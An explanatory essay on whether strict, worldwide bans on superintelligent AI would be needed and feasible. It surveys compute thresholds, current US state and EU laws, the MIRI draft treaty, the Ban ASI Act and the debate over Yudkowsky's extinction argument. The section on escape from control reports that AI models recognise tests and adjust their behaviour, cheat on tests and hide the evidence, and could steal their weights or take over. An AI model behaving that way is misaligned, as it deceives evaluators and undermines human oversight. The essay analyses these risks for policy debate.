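# Draconian regulation of dangerous AI: what it would require and whether it is feasible

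## What counts as draconian regulation, and how AI is built and regulated today

Draconian regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) is law that bans developing AI beyond some point before any harm has occurred, and enforces the ban worldwide with severe penalties and intrusive checks. No country has such a law. Its supporters mostly fear superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. They doubt that anybody yet knows how to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend, and they think a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone. Whether a law could stop companies from building superintelligence depends largely on what it takes to build.

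### What it takes to build a frontier model

Nearly all prominent AI systems are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers called weights. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay that urges governments to stop short of superintelligence, describes training as a program repeatedly making small changes to billions or trillions of weights to improve the network's score on some task. For a language model, the first task is usually to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The developer then trains it further on narrower goals, such as solving problems whose answers a computer can check. Developers don't write the resulting behaviour by hand, and nobody can yet determine it by examining the weights, so an inspector has to test a model to find out whether it is dangerous. Because tests only sample what the model might do, regulators look for something easier to measure.

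Training takes data, algorithms (the training methods) and a great many specialised chips. Data and algorithms are files and ideas, so they cross borders far more easily than chips. Aguirre's chapter *How to not build AGI* compares large amounts of computing power with enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Aguirre adds that chips are easier to regulate than uranium in one respect, because the manufacturer can build locks into them.

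The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, published a draft treaty to halt progress toward it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and it calls both models near-frontier. American state laws reserve the term "frontier model" for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, at least twenty times as much.

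A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs a big cluster. One Nvidia H100, the standard unit for counting computing power, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, and a well-run cluster gets perhaps half of that. At that speed, sixteen H100s would need about 400 years to finish the run. Finishing in 100 days would take some 23,000 of them, joined by a fast network because the chips must keep exchanging partial results. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that rate, the chips would cost over $700 million, excluding the building and electricity. Newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, but a run of this size still needs too much hardware to hide easily.

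A legal limit set in FLOP becomes less strict each year, though, because algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues expect future models trained at their proposed limit to be more capable than today's models trained with the same amount of computing, "potentially much more". Aguirre concedes that computing limits may have to fall over time, and that computing could stop being a useful measure.

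Training produces a model, and inference is running the finished model. A single answer takes very little computing compared with the training run, but a popular service produces billions of answers, using the same kinds of chips. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them and run a copy on a small fraction of the chips used to train it. If the developer releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, no authority can recall it. Rules about use are therefore harder to enforce than rules about training, because regulators have to track every copy rather than monitor a limited number of large sites.

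The line between training and inference is less clear than it used to be. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, the model attempts a problem many times, and the training program strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is inference.

### A scale of strictness

One can rank rules for frontier AI by how much they take out of the developer's hands.

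1. Published safety plans and incident reports. The developer decides what is safe enough, writes it down and tells the government when something goes badly wrong. California's SB 53 works this way.
2. Audits. An outsider checks whether the developer kept to its plan, as Illinois will require.
3. Approval before release. The developer has to convince a regulator first. Aguirre proposes licences in tiers, from simple notification for weak systems up to quantitative guarantees of safety and controllability, due before development even starts, for the strongest.
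4. Caps on training. Above a fixed number of FLOP, nobody may train at all. Aguirre would start at 10^27 and would also limit how fast a model may run. The MIRI draft agreement sets its ban at 10^24 and requires approval and monitoring from 10^22 upward.
5. An outright ban, with prison for those who break it. The nearest American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026.

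The large jump in strictness comes when a company needs approval before release, because the burden of proof is then on the company. Under a regime of plans and audits, it may go ahead whatever the documents show, as long as they are honest and it follows them. Under a cap, a company can't exceed the limit whatever it proves, unless the law changes. Regimes on the same step can also differ greatly. The two caps above are a factor of 1,000 apart, and MIRI's cap is below the level of models that people could already download in 2025.

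### The laws that exist

California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and the California Legislature's own analysis called its approach "very light-touch". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text, whose main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above 10^26 FLOP. Such a company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, but the law sets no minimum for how cautious the plan must be. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by helping with weapons of mass destruction, by carrying out cyberattacks or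 serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The company must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend this design as a way to gather evidence. Companies know most about their own models, so the state lets them choose their safety practices but makes them disclose enough for officials to check. They add that SB 53 should not be the final law on the subject, and an early test supports them. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, regards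 the narrower law as a mistake. The law's definitions show how such a gap can arise. Loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a cyberattack only if the harm reaches the catastrophic level. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls is reportable without any injury, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. A model could break into another firm's computers and cost it a few million dollars without meeting any of these conditions.

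New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended bill closely follows California's law but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours (New York State Senate, 2026). It also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence mainly in form, because the statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to refuse one on safety grounds. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Breaches of the main duties carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Before the amendment, the limits were $10 million and $30 million,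 according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026, and which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* singles out the law's annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires. DLA Piper (2026) found that where those two states differed, Illinois legislators generally took the more robust version. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, starts the audits in 2028. It bars financial ties between auditor and developer, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, and requires the company to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. The fines match New York's. But the auditor checks compliance with the company's own plan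 and the law's paperwork requirements, so a company that faithfully carried out a reckless plan could pass.

The European Union's AI Act has the strongest enforcement powers of the four. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must document them, and makers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order corrective measures (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It can fine a provider €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that the powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters. The power to block a model's sale is close to requiring approval before release, except that a company doesn't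 have to ask permission and the regulator must step in to stop the sale.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 loosened other parts of the Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the changes. Duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, policing and medical devices, now start in December 2027 or August 2028. The amendment also widened the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, and banned AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. That ban starts on December 2, 2026, according to the calendar of the Slovenian regulator AKOS. These bans apply to particular uses and do not limit how capable a model may be. Banned practices carry the Act's highest fine, which is 7 percent of global revenue according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

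Europe can impose much larger fines than U.S. states can. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a European fine of 3 percent would be $1.5 billion, while California's maximum for one violation is less than a thousandth of that.

### Five marks of a draconian law

AI regulation is draconian if it acts before harm occurs, covers development as well as use, carries criminal penalties, requires intrusive checks, and must reach every country to work. We can test this definition against two familiar regulatory regimes outside AI.

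Nuclear material licensing is strict by nearly all of these marks. An American company needs a licence to hold plutonium or enriched uranium in any significant quantity, even for peaceful use. Making the material without permission is illegal whether or not it is misused, and deliberate violators can go to prison. Inspectors count the stock, and in most countries the International Atomic Energy Agency sends its own inspectors. The regime only partly meets the last mark, because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea announced its withdrawal, and the treaty lets five states keep their weapons. Most people don't notice the regime in their daily lives. Unlike a flat cap on AI training, however, it grants licences.

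An ordinary product recall should not count as draconian, and by most of the criteria it doesn't. When a carmaker recalls cars because a brake part cracks, the firm may go on designing cars, the usual penalty is civil, officials work largely from the company's own records, and each country can run its own recall. But a recall can meet the first criterion, "before harm", because it can happen before anyone is hurt. That criterion should therefore require that the law forbid the activity itself, without waiting for evidence that a particular product is faulty.

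By that standard, none of the four AI laws is draconian. They do affect development, since the state laws cover models a company uses only in-house and the European inspection powers are fairly intrusive. But they let companies train whatever they like, and the penalties for breaking the frontier-model rules are civil. The MIRI draft agreement does meet the standard, because it would ban training above its limit, give inspectors continuing physical access to chips, and forbid clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Its drafters also say that a halt must extend to all countries to be effective.

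Supporters of strict rules often reject the word "draconian". Aguirre wants hard global caps and, in some cases, personal criminal liability, yet he calls his plan "minimally invasive" and denies that it needs "privacy-shattering surveillance". He argues that a handful of companies control the supply of chips, and that oversight could rely on readings from the hardware without access to anyone's data or models. His argument is reasonable, but it depends on where he sets the cap. By the arithmetic above, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 230,000 H100s for 100 days, which few organisations could hide. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes only about 230, at a cost of about $7 million, so enforcing a cap at that level would mean inspecting many more buildings.

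Scher and colleagues defend their draft differently. They grant that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technologies but make an exception for superintelligence. They describe their limits on research as narrowly targeted, want people to keep the AI applications they already have, and point out that the nuclear industry accepts stringent precautions against far less likely and far smaller disasters. If they objected to the word "draconian", it would be on grounds of proportion, since Draco was notorious for punishing the theft of fruit with death. The five marks do not measure proportion, so a law could have all of them and still be proportionate if the danger is as large as its supporters believe.

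## The argument that the choice is strict law or extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, has argued for almost two decades that superintelligence would kill everyone. In April 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Yudkowsky (2026) explained in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* why he thinks law is the only remedy. He calls for a ban on making AI more capable, with the limit set conservatively short of superintelligence. For the details, he points to the MIRI draft agreement, which would require data centres to be monitored.

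1. Developers can build superintelligence with methods that are already in view.
2. By default, a superintelligence would escape human control and kill everyone.
3. Nobody could undo the harm and try again.
4. Stopping one company or one country would only delay it.
5. So only a law that states enforce everywhere can prevent extinction.
6. Society can learn this soon enough to pass such a law.

The four claims above do not strictly imply that only universal law can prevent extinction. That conclusion also requires that nothing else will prevent it, whether a solution to alignment, a long stall in progress, or something else. Even if Yudkowsky is right that the choice is between strict law and extinction, society might not learn this in time for governments to act.

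### Whether developers can build it

Yudkowsky describes two routes. Researchers might find a breakthrough, or language models might get good enough at adjusting AI designs to produce a smarter model, which would then produce an even smarter one. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave further reasons in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Kraus (2025) lists in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*: some executives openly plan to build superintelligence and expect to profit from it, AI systems could automate AI research, and nothing in physics keeps silicon minds inferior to biological ones.

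Those reasons suggest that superintelligence is possible, but not that it is close. Paul Christiano thinks it may be very close. He helped invent the standard method for training models on human feedback, heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks for himself. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry doesn't slow down. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, part of his evidence is that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

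AI's performance in mathematics may be a poor guide to its performance elsewhere, because a computer can check a proof. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a growing gap between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones. Kapoor and colleagues tested AI agents on open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. If models can't do research that a computer can't grade, AI self-improvement may be slow or may not happen at all. But Kapoor and colleagues also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and one round of rejected papers is weak evidence about the next generation of models.

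### Whether it would escape control

Because training produces behaviour that nobody designed, Yudkowsky expects methods of control that work on weaker models to fail on much stronger ones. Even when engineers understand the parts of a design, it rarely works at a vastly larger scale without further trial and error. In the book's more detailed version of the argument, as Kraus reports it, training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it behave as if it wants things, just as a chess engine behaves as if it wants to win. But those wants may not be the ones its trainers intended. Natural selection favoured people who survived and reproduced, but it also left them craving ice cream. An AI with stray goals wouldn't need to hate humans to kill them. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, another review of the book, gives the example of a project that uses up the oxygen in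 the atmosphere.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the comparison with evolution. They have an interest in the answer, because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics, they report, expect its work to destroy the world. But their objection is a good one. Natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent, the algorithm that trains neural networks, adjusts every weight directly. Barnett and colleagues think this makes training more like upbringing, which is fairly predictable. For example, a child raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. They add that the bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares call alien, such as blackmail, cheating and antisemitic abuse, is distinctly human.

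This makes misalignment look less certain, but superintelligence could still be unsafe, because human motives could be very dangerous in a system with superhuman power. Today's mostly friendly behaviour is also less reassuring than it seems. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning could explain away anybody's kindness. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. The comparison would be closer if the coworker had a record of cheating on tests and hiding the evidence, as Yudkowsky says recent models have done.

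The Argument's reviewer finds a different gap in the book, which barely defends its assumption that a superintelligence must have long-term goals of its own. Perhaps developers could build a much better version of ChatGPT that has no goal beyond answering questions. But companies are spending billions of dollars on agents that act independently, because customers want AI employees. Even if a harmless superintelligence is possible, something has to stop people from building a dangerous one.

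Kraus doubts that a hostile superintelligence would necessarily win, since intelligence is not the same as power. Tighter security at AI companies could keep a model from stealing its own weights, and better controls at biology labs could keep it from starting a pandemic. Cheap, fast models could read everything a stronger one writes. Billions of other AI agents might also resist a hostile superintelligence, although Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humans wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side. The Argument's reviewer is unconvinced by much of Yudkowsky and Soares's book but agrees with them here, comparing human plans to contain a superintelligence to five-year-olds plotting against their parents and adding that people might not follow even a good plan. Christiano adds that an AI could recruit human allies and sow confusion, so that an ordinary person couldn't tell whether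 a government was fighting a rogue AI or abusing an obedient one.

Informed people disagree widely about the odds of solving alignment. Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than an even chance of letting humans control superintelligence, and he hopes that AI systems will find the answer themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares consider that hope futile. They argue that an AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell a right solution from a wrong one. Kraus finds it hard to rule out systems clever enough to have useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone. The ideas would also have to be right, and somebody would have to check them.

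### Whether there would be a second chance

Cars and aircraft became safer because engineers could study crashes and fix the next version. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence might not allow this, since a system smart enough to defeat humanity may show no sign of danger until it is ready to act. He and Soares draw a sharp line at the point where an AI becomes able to kill everyone. Every safeguard must already work by then, because developers can no longer count on correcting the AI afterward.

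Barnett and colleagues see a continuum instead. They note that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't easily take over the world, and that AIs will spend time in that middle range too. Developers made successive models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 much more controllable by finding and patching problems. Kraus likewise finds that the book never makes clear why there should be a clean break between systems weak enough to study and systems strong enough to end the experiment.

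The middle range helps only if systems show their faults while in it and stay there long enough for people to act. A model that recognises tests may hide its faults. Carmakers had decades to act, while AI developers may have a year or so if Christiano's estimate is roughly right. Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that a fix that works on a weak system may fail on a strong one, much as tests on Earth can't guarantee that a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Engineers have landed working spacecraft on Mars, but they lost several others, and people might not get the chance to learn from a similar failure with a superintelligence.

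### Why stopping one company or country would not be enough

Yudkowsky's case against partial measures is mostly that others would replace any person or company that stopped. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, which he runs, Google would fire him and appoint someone else. If Google's founders closed its AI research, the researchers would move to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it would have bought, because Nvidia already sells everything it makes. If the person about to make the next discovery died, another researcher would make a similar one a few months later.

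Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to national bans. When politicians asked him about a national ban on new data centres, he replied that a superintelligence can kill people just as easily from a data centre abroad. The politicians later added to their proposal a ban on exporting the chips to countries without similar rules. A local campaign against coal achieves something in proportion to its size, because closing one power station slightly reduces warming. He thinks that shutting down 5 percent of AI research, by contrast, would not save 5 percent of the people but would only delay everyone's death slightly.

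He rejects unlawful violence for the same reason. An attack on an executive or a building leaves every other company running, so it couldn't save anyone. He compares it to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't work no matter how sure the parent was of the diagnosis. Violence also loses the movement public sympathy, and he cites statistics that nonviolent movements more often reach their goals, particularly in countries with working police. Some violent revolutions have succeeded, including the American one, but his argument that other companies would keep running doesn't depend on the historical record. The force behind a law is different because people can predict and avoid it, and because it can apply to every company at once. He accepts that states might ultimately have to use military force against a country that defied the ban.

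But delay is more useful than Yudkowsky allows. His remedy needs years of persuasion and negotiation, so anything that postpones superintelligence gives that remedy a better chance of arriving first. For example, Constantin reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which would take at least several months and possibly a year. Otherwise, if the companies later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their methods and race ahead. Christiano admits that few people share his view, but he thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it. A pause by those two companies wouldn't stop the others, but it could still matter a great deal if the two were well ahead.

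### The general form of the argument

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a broader version of this argument about all technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently exits the "semi-anarchic default condition".

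That condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns. No institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake. And people have the usual range of motives, so many pursue their own interests and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation below extinction, at the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

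Nuclear weapons were a grey ball, he argues, because making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. If a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass had been enough, hundreds of people might each have destroyed a city. He calls that scenario a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology makes mass destruction too easy. In Type-2a, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating. In Type-2b, many people each do a little damage that adds up. In Type-0, a technology carries a hidden risk that even well-coordinated actors would misjudge.

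How severe a law would have to be depends partly on which of Bostrom's types superintelligence belongs to. He gives a close parallel from 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, but if they had left a 1 percent chance that would take ten more years to resolve, the project's leaders might still have gone ahead for fear of a German bomb. An AI company that worries about the risk but worries more about its rivals is in a similar position. This is Type-2a, and an agreement among a few powers could fix it. If every company underestimates the danger, the problem is Type-0, and an agreement would do little until somebody produced better evidence. The worst case is Type-1, because if algorithmic progress ever let people build superintelligence on ordinary computers, enforcement would have to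 reach individuals everywhere.

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and strong global governance. He considers a halt to all technology unrealistic, but thinks it can make sense to forgo particularly dangerous lines of research. He puts most weight on policing and governance, though he grants that such powers could themselves do harm. Yudkowsky's narrower plan would restrict one technology through international agreement. He says this would not need a worldwide tyranny, because hardly anyone could spend billions of dollars on an illegal data centre. Bostrom also claims less than Yudkowsky. He leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but says nobody should be at all confident that it is false.

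Yudkowsky and Bostrom draw different lessons from nuclear history about whether society can learn in time. Yudkowsky points out that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting the bomb. They were wrong, and the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on non-proliferation while hating each other. Bostrom stresses that both sides accepted the danger of annihilation for decades and achieved only limited disarmament, though they could have reduced the danger by scrapping most of their weapons. He adds that the deadline for dealing with a danger could come soon after the danger becomes obvious, or even before. The two readings are compatible, because states did better at keeping new countries from getting the bomb than at persuading existing owners to give it up. Yudkowsky's comparison is closer for now because nobody has a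 superintelligence yet, but it would stop applying once somebody did.

### Outcomes that the two-way choice leaves out

Alignment could succeed without any ban. Kraus notes that AI developers, unlike evolution, can stop the process, test the result and change the training. They can also use each generation of models to make the next one safer. But Bostrom observes that one actor's caution achieves little if careless actors rush in afterward with the same technology. Whoever aligned a superintelligence would still need a way to stop others from building a misaligned one, or to defend against it.

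Progress could also stall, as The Argument's reviewer hopes. The reviewer guesses that current projects will produce systems that are superhuman in some respects but far from a general superintelligence. Forecasters don't expect a stall soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey about the length of software tasks that AI can complete with an 80 percent success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. The best result in April was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave an even chance of eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, expected eight hours by 2028. Even if progress did stall, the stall might be temporary, and the danger would return when progress resumed.

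Kapoor and colleagues argue for an outcome in which society adapts. They call advanced AI transformative but expect the pace of society's transformation to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by AI's capabilities. AI may find drugs much faster, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They say that many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics wrongly assume a superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles. They want a broad set of defences that includes alignment but centres on resilience, which they consider the most neglected part. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of the three, compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects the idea of it as a separate species.

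The bottleneck argument is persuasive about AI that people choose to adopt. Hospitals and courts change slowly, and an AI company can't sell to them faster than they will buy. The argument is less persuasive about a system trying to seize power, which wouldn't wait for anyone's approval. Resilience is more likely to help against such a system, because stronger computer security and safer biology labs would obstruct a hostile AI as well as a human terrorist. Kraus and Yudkowsky disagree about whether these measures would obstruct a superintelligence.

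Milder rules might also be enough, particularly if alignment is fairly easy. Many people who worry about extinction favour audits, monitoring and research now, with tougher regulation if the evidence gets worse. The Argument's reviewer describes Yudkowsky's reply that if a plane has a 50 percent chance of crashing, the airline should ground it first and run the tests afterwards. The reviewer agrees that rushing ahead is insane but doesn't think the book has proved that waiting for more evidence is too risky. That risk depends on whether the evidence would arrive before the disaster, which is again the question of whether there would be a second chance.

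The choice between strict law and extinction leaves out other bad outcomes. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued that people using AI would probably cause serious harm long before any rogue system could, and that AI companies might exploit fear of extinction to entrench their own power. They thought most of the experts then warning of extinction believed that runaway AI was some way off. They wrote that those experts should shut down their data centres if they thought current systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone. In 2026 Christiano sees a serious risk within 6 to 12 months, so at least his view is close to that one. The warning about human misuse remains relevant, and a law aimed only at superintelligence would do little about a government that used weaker AI to entrench itself.

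### What experts think the risk is

In autumn 2023 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked each participant one of three similar questions about extinction, concerning AI advances in general, humans' inability to control AI, or the next 100 years (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The 1,321 who answered the general question gave a median probability of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because some people gave very large numbers. The journal version reports that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction.

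These figures don't exactly measure the risk of extinction without strict laws. The question combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a respondent might have imagined most people surviving. It also didn't specify what laws would be in force, so a researcher who agreed with Yudkowsky's essay but expected a successful ban could have given a low number.

The answer also depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience of an event at Harvard, and their mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent. People who attend an event about extinction are not a random sample, but technical skill doesn't guarantee a well-informed view either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the core concepts of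 AI safety.

Christiano's estimate is newer and much higher. Opening the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells 2026) gives Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and are in charge, and nobody, not even the American president, could stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require it. If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the risk at about 50 percent over the three years, equivalent to a constant risk of about 21 percent a year. A week later he told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly more than 10 percent if developers raced without precautions. One expert's judgement can't overturn a survey of thousands, but most of what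 alarms him happened after the survey closed.

The case for strict law does not need probabilities as high as his. If the survey's median of 5 percent referred only to extinction, it would still mean more than 400 million expected deaths in a world of 8.3 billion people. But a lower probability does change how remedies compare. If extinction is otherwise certain, almost any sacrifice to prevent it is justified. At 5 percent, a mild rule that removed most of the risk might be better than a harsh one that removed slightly more.

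### A model of competing rates

A simple calculation makes it easier to see what the omitted outcomes do to the argument. Suppose that each year there is a 5 percent chance that governments adopt a strict law that works, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Whichever happens first ends the race. In the other 85 percent of cases nothing happens, and the next year starts with the same odds. The chance that law comes first is

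0.05 + (0.85 × 0.05) + (0.85² × 0.05) + … = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10) = 1/3.

The chance that an outcome comes first is its yearly rate divided by the sum of all the rates. If safety, for example through successful alignment, is a third outcome with a rate of 10 percent a year, law comes first only 20 percent of the time, while catastrophe and safety each come first 40 percent of the time. The other rows of the table show what happens if a measure short of a ban halves the yearly risk of catastrophe.

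| Law, per year | Catastrophe, per year | Safe third outcome, per year | Law first | Catastrophe first | Safe outcome first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | 33% | 67% | none |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 5% | 5% | none | 50% | 50% | none |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Leaving out the safe outcome therefore exaggerates both the danger and the importance of law. The table also contradicts the claim that partial measures only postpone catastrophe. Even where law is the only way to avoid catastrophe, halving the rate of catastrophe raises the chance of avoiding it from a third to a half, because there is more time for the law to take effect. In the last row, where a slowdown delays alignment research as much as it delays the danger, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 40 to 33 percent, a much smaller gain than in the row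 above.

All these rates are invented, and real ones would not stay constant. If catastrophe were impossible for the first three years because nobody had built a superintelligence yet, the chance of law coming first in the two-way race would rise from 33 to 43 percent. If the risk grew each year as models improved, a late start on the law would do more harm than the table suggests. The rates also affect one another. A frightening accident could make a law much more likely, while an arms race could raise the risk of catastrophe and make both other outcomes less likely.

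In the model, a law is also permanent and completely effective once governments pass it. Suppose instead that a ban had a 2 percent chance each year of failing catastrophically, while researchers working under it had a 10 percent chance each year of solving alignment. The ban would then end safely five times in six. If the researchers made no progress, the ban would eventually fail.

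## Deciding what to prohibit, at what level and for how long

A strict law has to specify which acts are crimes, a detail the model of competing rates left out, and the leading proposals disagree about it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Ban ASI Act) mostly forbids AI systems with certain abilities. The MIRI draft agreement forbids training runs above a certain size. Plan A, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, lets AI keep improving under a ceiling that governments raise in steps.

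### The proposals

Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems short of it. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system counts as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, starting at once and ending when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

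The bill's broadest provision bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the definition covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call mentions three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one such characteristic, including for use inside a company.

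*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar released before introducing the bill, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate the bans or try to circumvent them. The sponsors compare this to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", in which the government dissolves them. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from existing systems and the destruction of any superintelligence.

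Under the MIRI draft agreement, by contrast, whether training is legal depends only on the size of the run, not on the model's abilities. Runs need approval from 10^22 FLOP and are banned above 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and because they think a threshold that is too high would do far more damage than one that is too low. They also want the halt to come before anybody builds AI that can automate AI research, since progress after that could become too fast to control. The governments in charge could change the thresholds during negotiations or afterward.

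These thresholds fit the draft's limit of sixteen H100-equivalents outside monitored buildings. Somebody with a legal, unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s, running at half their top speed, would need about two weeks to perform 10^22 operations and break the approval rule, but about four years to perform 10^24 and break the ban itself.

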